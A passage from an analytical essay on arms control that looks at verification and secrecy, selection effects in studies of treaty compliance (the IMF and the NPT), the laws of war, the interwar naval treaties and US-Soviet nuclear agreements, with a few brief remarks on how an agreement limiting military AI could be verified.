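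Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that there would have been no war without the trade-off seems too strong. The American campaign against Saddam made inspections dangerous to him, but it also gave him reason to doubt that disclosure would ever end the sanctions, and we can't separate these two effects in this case. Some of the early obstruction did hide real programmes. Coe and Vaynman's evidence that inspectors could have established the truth is that the Iraq Survey Group later did, but it was working in an occupied country. Still, the case shows that a government can give up a weapon and refuse to reveal the secrets that would prove it has done so.

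### Did they choose cases that fit?

Coe and Vaynman also study the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. They say they chose the three cases because the periods, weapons and states differ widely. Between the wars, governments limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles after redesigning the inspections to expose less.

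These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure covers all the spending in rivalries where the trade-off was sometimes severe, so it doesn't measure how much spending the trade-off caused. Iraq is also an extreme case, since few governments face inspections influenced by a state that is trying to overthrow them.

The selection includes agreements as well as failures, so it is not one-sided. The larger problem is telling whether a trade-off was severe. Coe and Vaynman rely mostly on what officials said, and officials who dislike a limit for other reasons can complain about the inspectors instead. Private records are more convincing. In 1932, for example, the British Admiralty told the Cabinet that inspections might reveal how dangerously low some of its stocks of war material had fallen. The Admiralty is unlikely to have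 invented this, because it made the navy look weak.

Comparing two rounds of talks about the same missiles is also better than comparing different weapons. But Soviet leaders decided they could tolerate inspections while much else in their foreign policy was changing. They may have wanted a deal first and become relaxed about inspectors afterwards. A better test would rate the severity of many proposed limits before looking at which succeeded.

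### Telling military from civilian

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) come closer to such a test in *Dual Use Deception*. They examine 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, divide some into periods to get 29 cases, and rate each case on two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how much its military and civilian development overlap, how its users deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian versions look alike. If the technology is also widely used, they see more that is unrelated to the limit.

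| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites. Agreements face few information problems. | Warships, aircraft, artillery. Agreements rely on spying or restricted inspections. |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements are narrow, and some allow intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

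States can agree to limit a technology even when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, as they did with nuclear technology. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors inside civilian facilities. States could accept them because inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces from a nuclear plant. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they did not mention any wider danger to national security.

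Anti-satellite weapons were harder to limit. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could create an unacceptable risk by disclosing information. A third round of talks in the late 1980s also failed, although both governments had seen that an arms race in space could make war more likely.

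The two studies disagree about why Washington and Moscow managed to limit long-range missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence could already find the main Soviet launch sites in 1962, but could not easily tell military missiles from space rockets. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites. Both changes probably helped.

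Vaynman and Volpe's results fit their theory well, but the fit may overstate the evidence for it. They rated the technologies knowing which ones had produced agreements, and the results depend a good deal on where they divide a technology's history. Only five cases fall in the worst group, which they call the "dead zone". One of those, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, which they count as support for their theory because of the treaty's serious verification problems. Another, motor vehicles, may have no treaty simply because states had little reason to want one.

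Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the wars, including civilian ones. Violations would have been easier to spot and inspections perhaps unnecessary, but the powers would have lost the civilian use of cars and lorries. With a dual-use technology, a government may have to give up more commerce to protect its secrets from inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that signs of military use will be hidden in a system's code, which states will not show to rivals because so many other military and commercial products will depend on it. This is a forecast, since the 24 technologies they studied do not include AI. They left out technologies that only enable other weapons or serve as components, partly because including them would have made their theory look stronger than it was. The forecast also depends on inspectors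 needing to see inside the AI systems, which they might not need to do if a limit relied on hardware checks on AI chips.

One suggestion is to restrict what states do with AI instead of what they build, although violations would then become known only after the damage. The Shenzhen understanding is a rule of this kind, but it is even harder to check because nobody can tell from the effects of a strike whether a human approved it.

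### When rivals take the risk

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that rivals agree to inspections, despite the dangers, mainly when politics in the other country becomes unsettled. She calls this domestic political volatility, meaning significant changes in a state's political conditions that might lead to a new foreign policy.

Suppose a government values a deal with an honest rival at 3. It would lose 4 if the rival cheated secretly, or only 1 if inspectors caught the cheating early, and inspections would subtract 0.5 whether or not the rival cheated. If the government thinks its rival has a 10 percent chance of being honest, it should refuse any deal, since even with inspections it would expect to lose 1.1. If a change of leader raises that chance to 40 percent, a deal with inspections is worth 0.1, while one without them would still lose 1.2. The government still thinks its rival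 will probably cheat, but it now has a reason to agree to a deal with inspections. Vaynman calls this path "risking".

In her other path, "hedging", two governments start out trusting each other and may need no formal agreement. If one becomes less predictable, they may write down their understanding and add light reporting.

Vaynman's main example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, while Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman argues that these doubts probably made the treaty possible. She also tests the theory statistically, using changes of cabinet or leader in one set of tests and demonstrations, riots and strikes in another.

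The theory helps explain why a state might accept a limit it had previously refused, even though neither the weapon nor the inspections had changed. But political upheaval is far more common than arms control, so upheaval cannot be enough by itself to produce an agreement. The 1987 treaty is also an awkward test of the theory, because Gorbachev's arrival made Soviet policy harder to predict, but he also wanted agreements. It is difficult to know which mattered more.

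### What a refusal is evidence of

Losing secrecy is part of the burden of accepting a limit, so a state that rejects a limit because of its inspections still fits the claim that states escape burdensome limits. But the burden may have little to do with the weapon. Analysts who assume that a state values whatever it refuses to limit will overestimate how much military advantage matters, as American officials did with Iraq.

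The opposite mistake is to blame secrecy for every refusal, which is as circular as inferring a limit's burden from a state's defection. How a state negotiates can help show why it refused. If it accepts a limit that rivals can check from outside, or agrees once negotiators redesign the inspections to expose less, secrecy was probably the obstacle. If it still refuses, it more likely wants the weapon.

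Neutral inspectors who report only whether a state is complying could in principle remove the trade-off. But both sides have to trust them, and after the CIA penetrated UNSCOM, governments with powerful enemies have reason not to.

The evidence will often remain ambiguous. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives of the kind a bomb needs. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors at those bases might also have gathered targeting information for a future attack. An honest government would have had good reason to keep them out, but a government secretly working on a bomb would have refused as well.

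## Statistical studies: does joining a treaty change what states do?

With records on many states, a researcher can compare those that joined a treaty with those that stayed out, but the selection effect often makes this comparison misleading. Suppose ten states join a ban on a weapon and none of them acquires it. Ten others stay out, and six of those acquire it.

| | Never meant to arm | Would arm if free to | States that arm |
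|---|---|---|---|
| The ten members | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| The ten outsiders | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| The same ten members, had there been no ban | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The ban reduced the share of members that arm by 20 percentage points, because eight of the ten would have stayed unarmed anyway. Comparing members with outsiders suggests a reduction of 60 points. Measuring the real effect requires knowing what the members would have done without the ban (the bottom row), which nobody can observe. Researchers have to estimate it from outsiders that resemble the members, and the estimate is less reliable when the resemblance is weaker.

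Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) offers a medical analogy. If doctors let people choose whether to take a new drug, the sick will take it and the healthy won't, so the drug may appear to make people ill. Similarly, a ban could look useless if it appealed mainly to states with dangerous neighbours, because those states are also the most tempted to arm.

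### A dispute about money

Political scientists have debated how to correct for selection most carefully in a monetary case, which is useful here only for its method. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as buying foreign currency to pay for imports. Many governments are tempted to break this promise when foreign currency runs short.

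The data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for non-signatories. Beth Simmons, who assembled the data, reported in 2000 that signing made restrictions at most 27 percentage points less likely after she controlled for measurable differences between the two groups.

Von Stein suspected that something Simmons could not measure, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policies, led states both to sign and to comply. The timing supports her, because among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually urged members to sign only after those members had reduced or removed their restrictions.

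Her correction uses one equation to predict which states sign and two to predict which impose restrictions, one for signatories and one for other states. If states that sign more readily than predicted also impose fewer restrictions than predicted, some unmeasured trait probably drives both. She found this pattern clearly among signatories and less clearly among the others. After she adjusted for that trait, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in a state's first year without them and had almost no effect from the second year on. She concluded that Article VIII mostly screens governments, meaning that those that sign would have avoided restrictions anyway.

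Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government may sign in good faith, meet a crisis it did not foresee, and keep its promise because it has staked its reputation on doing so. They added that some governments may have lifted restrictions early because they were preparing to sign, in which case the treaty caused part of the improvement before signature. Von Stein had anticipated this argument. She noted that governments restricted payments more often in later years than in the year they signed, and argued that governments building a reputation should not have slipped back in this way.

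The reply also showed how much such estimates depend on technical choices. Von Stein had changed several features of the original model at once, including how it handled the passage of time. When Simmons and Hopkins kept her model but removed the correction for hidden traits, the estimated effect for states that had restricted payments in the past year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points, so most of the drop from 27 points had other causes. Simmons and Hopkins also objected that one of her variables identified past signatories perfectly, which prevents this kind of model from producing the right estimate however much data it has.

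They preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar state that did not sign. Both states in a pair had to have restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. They also looked for similarity on many other measures, including openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, which they took as signs of political will. Of 66 signatories, between 42 and 47 had a suitable partner. They estimated that signing reduced restrictions by 24.2 points in the following year, with a margin of error from 3.9 to 43.1.

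That estimate probably overstates the treaty's effect. In one matched sample, the share of signatories with restrictions fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 percent before they signed, so these states were unlike typical signatories, which had already liberalised. The IMF rarely let a member sign with restrictions in place, so part of the later improvement may reflect the conditions of entry rather than the commitment itself. Simmons and Hopkins also followed each state for only one year after it signed, whereas von Stein's figures show restrictions gradually returning after about two years.

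Selection clearly explains some of the original gap between signatories and other states. How much depends on assumptions that researchers cannot settle from the data, even with thousands of observations of conduct that governments hardly hide.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The same problem is worse for nuclear programmes, because they are secret and there have been few of them. In *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article for the Washington research institute CSIS, Danny Bressler calls Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) the most advanced attempt to solve it.

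Fuhrmann and Lupu compared country-years, each covering one country in one year. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the treaty, as a guide to its willingness to commit, and used this estimate with other variables to match members' country-years with similar ones for non-members. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. They also found that members were less likely to acquire the weapons.

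Earlier results were less clear. Fuhrmann and Lupu listed thirteen quantitative studies, of which six linked membership to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Simply tallying these findings would be misleading, because the studies must draw largely on the same few nuclear programmes. Researchers disagree about when some programmes began and ended, and recoding a handful of events can change a result. With so few cases, a study can also easily miss a real effect.

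Bressler argues that more data would not solve the deeper problem, which is that the data do not show why a member state has no nuclear weapons. Some states joined because they never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to obtain civilian nuclear technology, and then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions or force kept them from getting it. In others, one government ratified the treaty and a more ambitious successor regretted it, but did not expel the inspectors for fear of revealing its plans. All of these states appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons, and all have every reason to claim that they never wanted any.

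The ideal experiment would assign treaty membership at random, but no government would allow that. Bressler therefore suggests that the treaty's effect may be what the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a fundamentally unidentified question, which researchers could not answer with the available data however well they analysed them.

One answer to this objection is a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn a result. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that it would have to be quite strong, which Bressler accepts as a point in their favour. This is only partly reassuring, because the hidden influence in question is whether a government secretly wants nuclear weapons, and few things could matter more to both its decision to join and its later conduct.

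Evidence about how the treaty works offers better support. In CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Bressler argues that inspections make a secret programme easier to discover and so may discourage some governments from starting one. No state has built a bomb while under the treaty's inspections. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test in 2006. But inspectors missed an Iraqi programme that in 1991 may have been less than a year from a test, and governments strengthened inspections because of that failure. This evidence makes it plausible that the treaty has an effect but doesn't show how large the effect is.

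Another study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, found that the non-proliferation regime (the treaty and the institutions around it) discourages states from starting nuclear programmes but makes states that already have one less likely to give it up. Selection might explain this result too. If the regime deters half-hearted governments, those that start a programme anyway will be unusually determined.

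It is also hard to separate the treaty's effect from that of the great powers that backed it. *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the treaty's prospects, attributes much of its success to American and Soviet leadership, and later to American leadership alone. Comparisons of members with non-members measure the effect of membership under those conditions, and the treaty might restrain states much less if the great powers stopped cooperating to enforce it.

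The treaty probably stopped some states from seeking nuclear weapons. The difference between 6.65 and 1.14 percent is the best available estimate of its effect on members, but it is probably too high because matching cannot account for a government's secret intentions.

### Rules that enemies keep in wartime

The laws of war test compliance between states that are already fighting and have no higher authority to enforce the rules. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, argues that a treaty helps enemies enforce its rules on each other through reciprocity, the threat of answering one violation with another.

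Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy*, covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. According to Chilton's review of the book, *Gaming the Laws of War*, Morrow divided each war into pairs of opponents and rated how well each side complied on nine issues, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians. When both opponents had ratified the relevant treaty, they were more likely to show restraint and, if restraint broke down, to answer violations in kind. In the 2007 article, democracies that ratified complied better than those that did not, but ratification made no difference to the conduct of non-democracies.

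Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War is the most striking example. About 4 percent of the western soldiers it captured died in its camps, compared with 57 percent of the Soviet soldiers. Germany and the western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, and the Soviet Union had not. But Nazi leaders regarded Slavs as racially inferior, and they might have let Soviet prisoners die even if the Soviet Union had ratified the treaties. The difference in death rates therefore fits Morrow's theory but doesn't show that ratification caused it.

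Compliance also varied by issue. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, Morrow (2009) finds that states have generally kept the treaties on chemical weapons, generally failed to spare civilians, and have a mixed record on prisoners. He finds lower compliance where individuals have more scope to break the rules. A frightened or vengeful soldier can shoot a prisoner on his own, but a gas attack normally needs stocks, training and orders. This supports the management view, since governments cannot fully control their soldiers.

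But weak control cannot explain the bombing of cities. The American aircrews who destroyed 22 percent of the buildings in Fukuoka in one night in June 1945 were carrying out a policy. Commanders on several sides believed that such raids would help them win, so a rule against them would have been a heavy burden. The difference between gas and bombing therefore fits the claim that states escape burdensome limits, though Morrow did not rate how burdensome each rule was.

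Posner argues in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that, under reciprocity, a state may still break a rule that puts it at a disadvantage, even if it expects the enemy to do the same. In the notation used earlier, such a state prefers R, where both sides fight without the limit, to C, where both keep it, so the threat of retaliation does not deter it. A state may also break a rule that handicaps its enemy, because it cannot expect the enemy to comply. If this is right, the average burden of a limit matters less than the burden on whichever side loses most by keeping it.

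Chilton points out that, in Morrow's theory, ratification matters because it reveals what governments are willing to accept, without changing what they want. This screening would be useful in itself, since a state that learns its rival intends to comply can safely hold back too. Pressing reluctant governments to ratify would make ratification less informative. The same may have happened with the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which 196 countries have joined. Researchers therefore have hardly any non-members to compare with members.

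A treaty that reassures rivals can also restrain states that never join it. Suppose that in the invented example above, a seventh outsider had been ready to arm, but felt safe enough not to once its neighbours joined. Comparing members with outsiders would leave out this benefit, and would make the treaty look weaker because fewer outsiders armed. Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison has the same limitation, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty may have prevented more proliferation overall than its effect on members suggests.

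### Substitutes for the price of restraint

None of these data sets records the price of restraint. At best they include circumstances that probably raise or lower it.

The IMF data come closest, because they follow many governments through good and bad years. In von Stein's analysis, signatories were more likely to impose restrictions when growth was slow, when the prices of their exports relative to their imports were volatile, or when they were borrowing from the IMF. Slow growth and volatile prices affected signatories about as much as non-signatories, so signing does not seem to have helped governments resist those pressures. This roughly fits the idea that states break limits more often when they have more to gain from doing so. But hard times also weaken a government's capacity to comply, as proponents of the management view would emphasise. And a worsening balance of payments, one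 of the problems that restrictions are supposed to relieve, affected signatories less than non-signatories, which suggests that signing may have helped governments resist some kinds of pressure.

Researchers use a state's military disputes and long-running rivalries to indicate how much it might want nuclear weapons, and its access to nuclear technology to indicate how easily it could build them. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li (2008) applied similar measures to the 109 states eligible to join nuclear-weapon-free zones, which are regional treaties that ban the weapons. States involved in military conflict, or with nuclear-related resources, were less likely to ratify. This supports the claim as it applies to whether states accept a limit at all.

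However, states that expected future conflict with the nuclear powers were more likely to ratify. Danger can increase both what a state gains from a treaty and what it gives up, so a measure of danger alone cannot show whether a limit requires a small or large sacrifice. Measures of technical capacity have a similar problem. The study that the Rising Powers Initiative summarises found that states able to build nuclear weapons were more likely to pursue and acquire them, but also more likely to abandon a programme, because they could restart it at less expense and so gave up less by stopping.

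There are even fewer lawful withdrawals to study. States cannot formally revoke their acceptance of Article VIII, and only North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its first fifty years. A direct test of the claim would need many states under the same limit, separate estimates of what each stood to lose and gain before it joined, and enough defections to compare. There have been too few defections from nuclear commitments for such a test. There have been plenty from the IMF commitment, but no government's survival depended on keeping it.

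## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Between the world wars, five governments limited their battleships, the most prized weapon of the day. The limits lasted almost fifteen years, until Japan withdrew. These treaties allow a closer test of self-interest than the nuclear statistics do, because the same states were bound by the same rules while the disadvantages of restraint changed. Historians can also read many of the private papers in which officials weighed those disadvantages.

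In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning new battle fleets. The American government called a conference amid fears of a naval race, Japan's growing power in the Pacific and rising tensions over China, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

The resulting *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (H.M. Stationery Office, 1924) limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It capped each power's total tonnage and barred new ships that exceeded 35,000 tons or carried guns larger than 16 inches. The powers also agreed not to start building capital ships for ten years, except for two British ships and some French and Italian replacements.

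| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Unfinished or planned capital ships on its scrapping list |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 13 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 4 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 14 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | None |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | None |

The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan), but not Hawaii, Singapore or Japan's main islands.

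### Why the limits were affordable

The 1922 treaty was deep relative to the building plans of 1921, because it cancelled 31 capital ships that the powers were building or planning. But nobody knows how many of those ships they would have finished. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) concludes that economic self-interest did at least as much as the desire for peace to produce naval limits. The First World War had drained Britain's wealth. Japan lacked the resources for an arms race with either Britain or the United States, and by 1921 its navy was taking about a third of the national budget.

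The United States could have outbuilt both Britain and Japan, but its voters did not want to pay for a race, and Congress pressed President Harding to call the conference. Arms Control Wonk (2012) notes that Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, knew Congress would not support a vigorous build-up. He therefore might never have had the money to finish some of the ships he offered to scrap, but they were still useful as a threat. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes Harding's plan if the other powers refused to agree: "God damn you, it's a race!"

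France and Italy gave up less at the start than the three largest navies, which alone had to scrap existing ships at once. France and Italy could also begin replacing old battleships in 1927, four years before the others. Italy won equality with France, which the French resented. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratios did not reflect the importance of each power's maritime interests and could not extend to other kinds of ship.

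Japan's admirals believed they needed at least 70 percent of American capital-ship tonnage to win a war, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy*. But American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams to its delegation and learned that Japan would accept 60 percent if the United States stopped fortifying its Pacific islands. Hughes held out for 60 percent, and Japan agreed.

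The telegrams show that, before it signed, Japan saw accepting fewer ships as a concession made in return for keeping American bases at a distance. Without a well-defended base in the western Pacific, an American fleet would have been much weaker there than its tonnage suggested. According to Weapons and Warfare, the ban on fortifications made Japan the dominant military power in the region. *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences*, a 1927 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal, called the ban's effect most unfortunate for the United States. Japan therefore gave up less than the ratio alone suggests.

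### The race moves to cruisers

The treaty did not cap the total for warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches. The United States had proposed a cap at the conference, as the article *Treaty Cruiser* recounts, but the powers did not adopt it. Navies soon built heavy cruisers as close to the size limit as they could. France and Japan in particular used the uncapped classes to compensate for their inferiority in capital ships, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*.

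This shift suggests that the battleship limits were restraining at least one navy, since a navy that can build all the battleships it wants has less reason to look for substitutes. It also means that navies saved less money overall than they saved on battleships.

President Coolidge tried to extend the limits at Geneva in 1927. France and Italy stayed away, and the other three failed to agree, mainly because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. They succeeded in London in 1930. The text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and set these totals for the smaller classes:

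| Class | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

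The treaty also closed a gap in the rules for aircraft carriers by counting those of 10,000 tons or less towards a country's total from 1930. The 1922 definition had covered only larger carriers.

France and Italy did not accept the new totals, so the other three needed protection in case outsiders built more ships. Under Article 21, a party that thought an outsider's new ships materially affected its security could exceed its own limit. It had to tell the others how much it would add and why, but did not need their consent. The others could then add ships in proportion. For example, if Britain had answered a French programme with 15,000 extra tons of destroyers, the United States could have added 15,000 tons and Japan about 10,500.

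This escape clause made the treaty safer to sign, but it also meant that one outsider's shipbuilding programme could lead all three parties to build more warships, including parties that programme did not threaten.

### Cheating by the ton

The treaties did not provide for inspections. Parties told each other the size of their new ships and got the rest of their information from spies and newspapers. Spies could not detect a small excess of tonnage, but Coe and Vaynman found that the British Admiralty thought this hardly mattered, because a large excess would be easy to see.

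Most known violations were fairly small. The *Atago* was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, calls Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers probably the worst offenders. Japan announced them at 8,500 tons, but they displaced about 11,000. Italy's *Zara* class exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than a tenth. Britain's heavy cruisers generally stayed within it.

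The two American aircraft carriers that exceeded their 33,000-ton limit are a more debatable case. The United States relied on a treaty clause that allowed up to 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack when a navy rebuilt an existing ship. Its argument was weak, because it was converting unfinished battlecruisers, not rebuilding ships already in service.

Some of the excess weight was accidental, since designers tried to fit more guns, armour and machinery into a hull than the limit allowed. But from 1930 each party had to report a new cruiser's tonnage on completion, so a navy that knowingly reported too low a figure was cheating, even if the excess had been a mistake. Japan's deception over the *Mogami* class began at the design stage. Its own design figure was about 9,500 tons, a thousand more than it announced. It also designed the ships to take 8-inch guns later,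 which would have made them heavy cruisers instead of light ones. Japan fitted those guns after the treaties had expired.

These violations gave Japan better cruisers but did not change the balance between the fleets. Even if all of Japan's heavy cruisers had been 20 percent over their declared weight, the excess would have totaled about 22,000 tons, less than the weight of one battleship.

### Japan withdraws

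The Washington treaty could not end before 31 December 1936. Any of its five parties could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time for the treaty to end on the earliest possible date.

Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to leave withdrawal rights out of an AI agreement if no outsider could catch up. The lack of an early exit may have helped the naval limits last, so the fact that they lasted doesn't prove that Japan was content with them throughout.

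Japan's aims had changed. Its army seized Manchuria, in north-east China, in 1931, and as Japan's ambitions in China grew, it had more need of a fleet that could keep the United States out of the western Pacific. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study, Japan's leaders thought, probably correctly, that naval limits might hinder imperial expansion.

Japan's navy had also been divided over the limits since 1922. Officers of the Treaty Faction thought a 60 percent ratio was the best Japan could expect and that it would lose an arms race. The Fleet Faction, led by Admiral Katō Kanji, wanted parity with the United States and Britain. In 1930 the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted the London treaty over the objections of the naval general staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he later died of the wound. Naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai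 Tsuyoshi, in 1932, and over the next two years the navy forced out leading members of the Treaty Faction. Militarists turned public opinion against the limits by appealing to anger at Western racism and fear of American domination.

The London treaty had given Japan 70 percent of American tonnage across the smaller classes, the share its admirals had wanted for capital ships. Even in heavy cruisers, where its formal share was 60 percent, Japan would have had 72 percent of American tonnage in 1935, because the United States planned to have only fifteen of its permitted eighteen by then. But the treaty let the Americans complete the last two in 1937 and 1938, so Japan's position would have worsened just after the limits expired. This gave Japan a reason to resist renewing them on the same terms.

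At a second London conference, which opened in December 1935, Japan demanded parity and then walked out (Eden Camp, *The London Naval Conference*). Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in March 1936 that limited the size of individual ships but not total tonnage. The treaty let its members exceed the limits if a country outside it did (Naval Gazing, 2019).

In 1935 Germany agreed to keep its fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. This required little sacrifice, because German shipyards would have needed many years to reach that level. The agreement also helped Hitler end Germany's diplomatic isolation and weaken cooperation between Britain and France. Britain renounced the remaining naval treaties when war began in September 1939.

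### Self-interest, politics or a treaty that worked?

Self-interest alone explains much of this history. The powers signed when they could not afford a race or did not want to pay for one, and they competed where they had set no limits. Japan left when its ambitions grew. Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, treats the naval limits as part of a political settlement as well as a military balance. The powers had also promised to respect each other's rights to their Pacific islands and to consult if an outsider threatened them. On this reading, Japan's expansion in China both made restraint more burdensome and reduced the agreement's value.

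But Japan's withdrawal may not have served its interests. Public support for disarmament had kept the American fleet below its treaty limits, so Japan already faced a weaker rival than the ratio allowed. Leaving could only encourage a much richer country to build more ships, as the Treaty Faction had warned. American compliance in these years is also weak evidence of the treaty's effect, since voters were keeping the fleet below the limits anyway.

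Domestic politics helps explain why Japan left despite this risk. Katō's Fleet Faction had objected to the ratio long before Japan seized Manchuria, and the London treaty had offered better ratios for most of the smaller classes, so the change in who controlled the navy must have mattered. But the conquest probably strengthened the faction's case, so the two causes are hard to separate. Politics also shaped British restraint. Lord Chatfield, a British admiral, complained that the Foreign Office and the Treasury had defeated the Admiralty over the London treaty. The navy saw the treaty's limits as a sacrifice, but they saved the Treasury money.

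The weakening of the American threat to start a naval race may have mattered as much as the change in Japan. In 1921 Harding could make that threat credibly, with fifteen capital ships under construction, including two that the treaty let the United States finish. By 1935, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study, the Roosevelt administration had no policy with which to compel Japan to reconsider, because American opinion so strongly favoured naval reduction. The study suggests that more flexible public opinion might have allowed the administration to threaten a new race. This supports the enforcement view, though it does not show that such a threat would have worked on Japan's new naval leaders.

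There is good evidence for the third reading, that the treaties themselves restrained the powers. Coe and Vaynman note that governments spent less on large warships for over a decade while they continued to arm in other ways. Tight budgets would have produced some of that saving without any treaty, but lack of money or interest cannot explain why Britain waited until 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired, to lay down two new battleships. Japan began the *Yamato*, of more than 60,000 tons, that November.

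## American, Soviet and Russian nuclear limits, 1972 to 2026

For most of the period from 1972 to February 2026, Washington and Moscow had at least one agreement that limited their long-range nuclear forces. They could check each other's compliance more easily than the naval powers could, because they could count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. Six agreements mattered most.

| Agreement | Cap for each side | What the two sides gave up | Means of checking | End |
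|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites, later one | Nationwide missile defence | Satellites | US withdrawal, 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Long-range missile launchers, near existing numbers | Little beyond future launchers | Satellites | Expiry in 1977, then informal observance |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 launchers and bombers, due to fall to 2,250 | Some older submarines and missiles | Satellites, missile test data | No ratification; US abandonment, 1986 |
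| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles | On-site inspection until 2001 | US withdrawal, 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Deep cuts on both sides | On-site inspection, data exchanges | Expiry, 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Over 200 American missiles and bombers, few Russian ones | Up to 18 inspections a year | Expiry, February 2026 |

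### Missile defence becomes worth more

The United States gave up less by signing the ABM Treaty in 1972 than the treaty's terms suggest. The historian John Maurer describes the American side of the talks in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. In March 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, proposed Safeguard, a system of a dozen sites that would give cities and missile forces a limited defence. He and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce something far better than the Soviets could build. But that August the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase, and the vice president had to break the tie.

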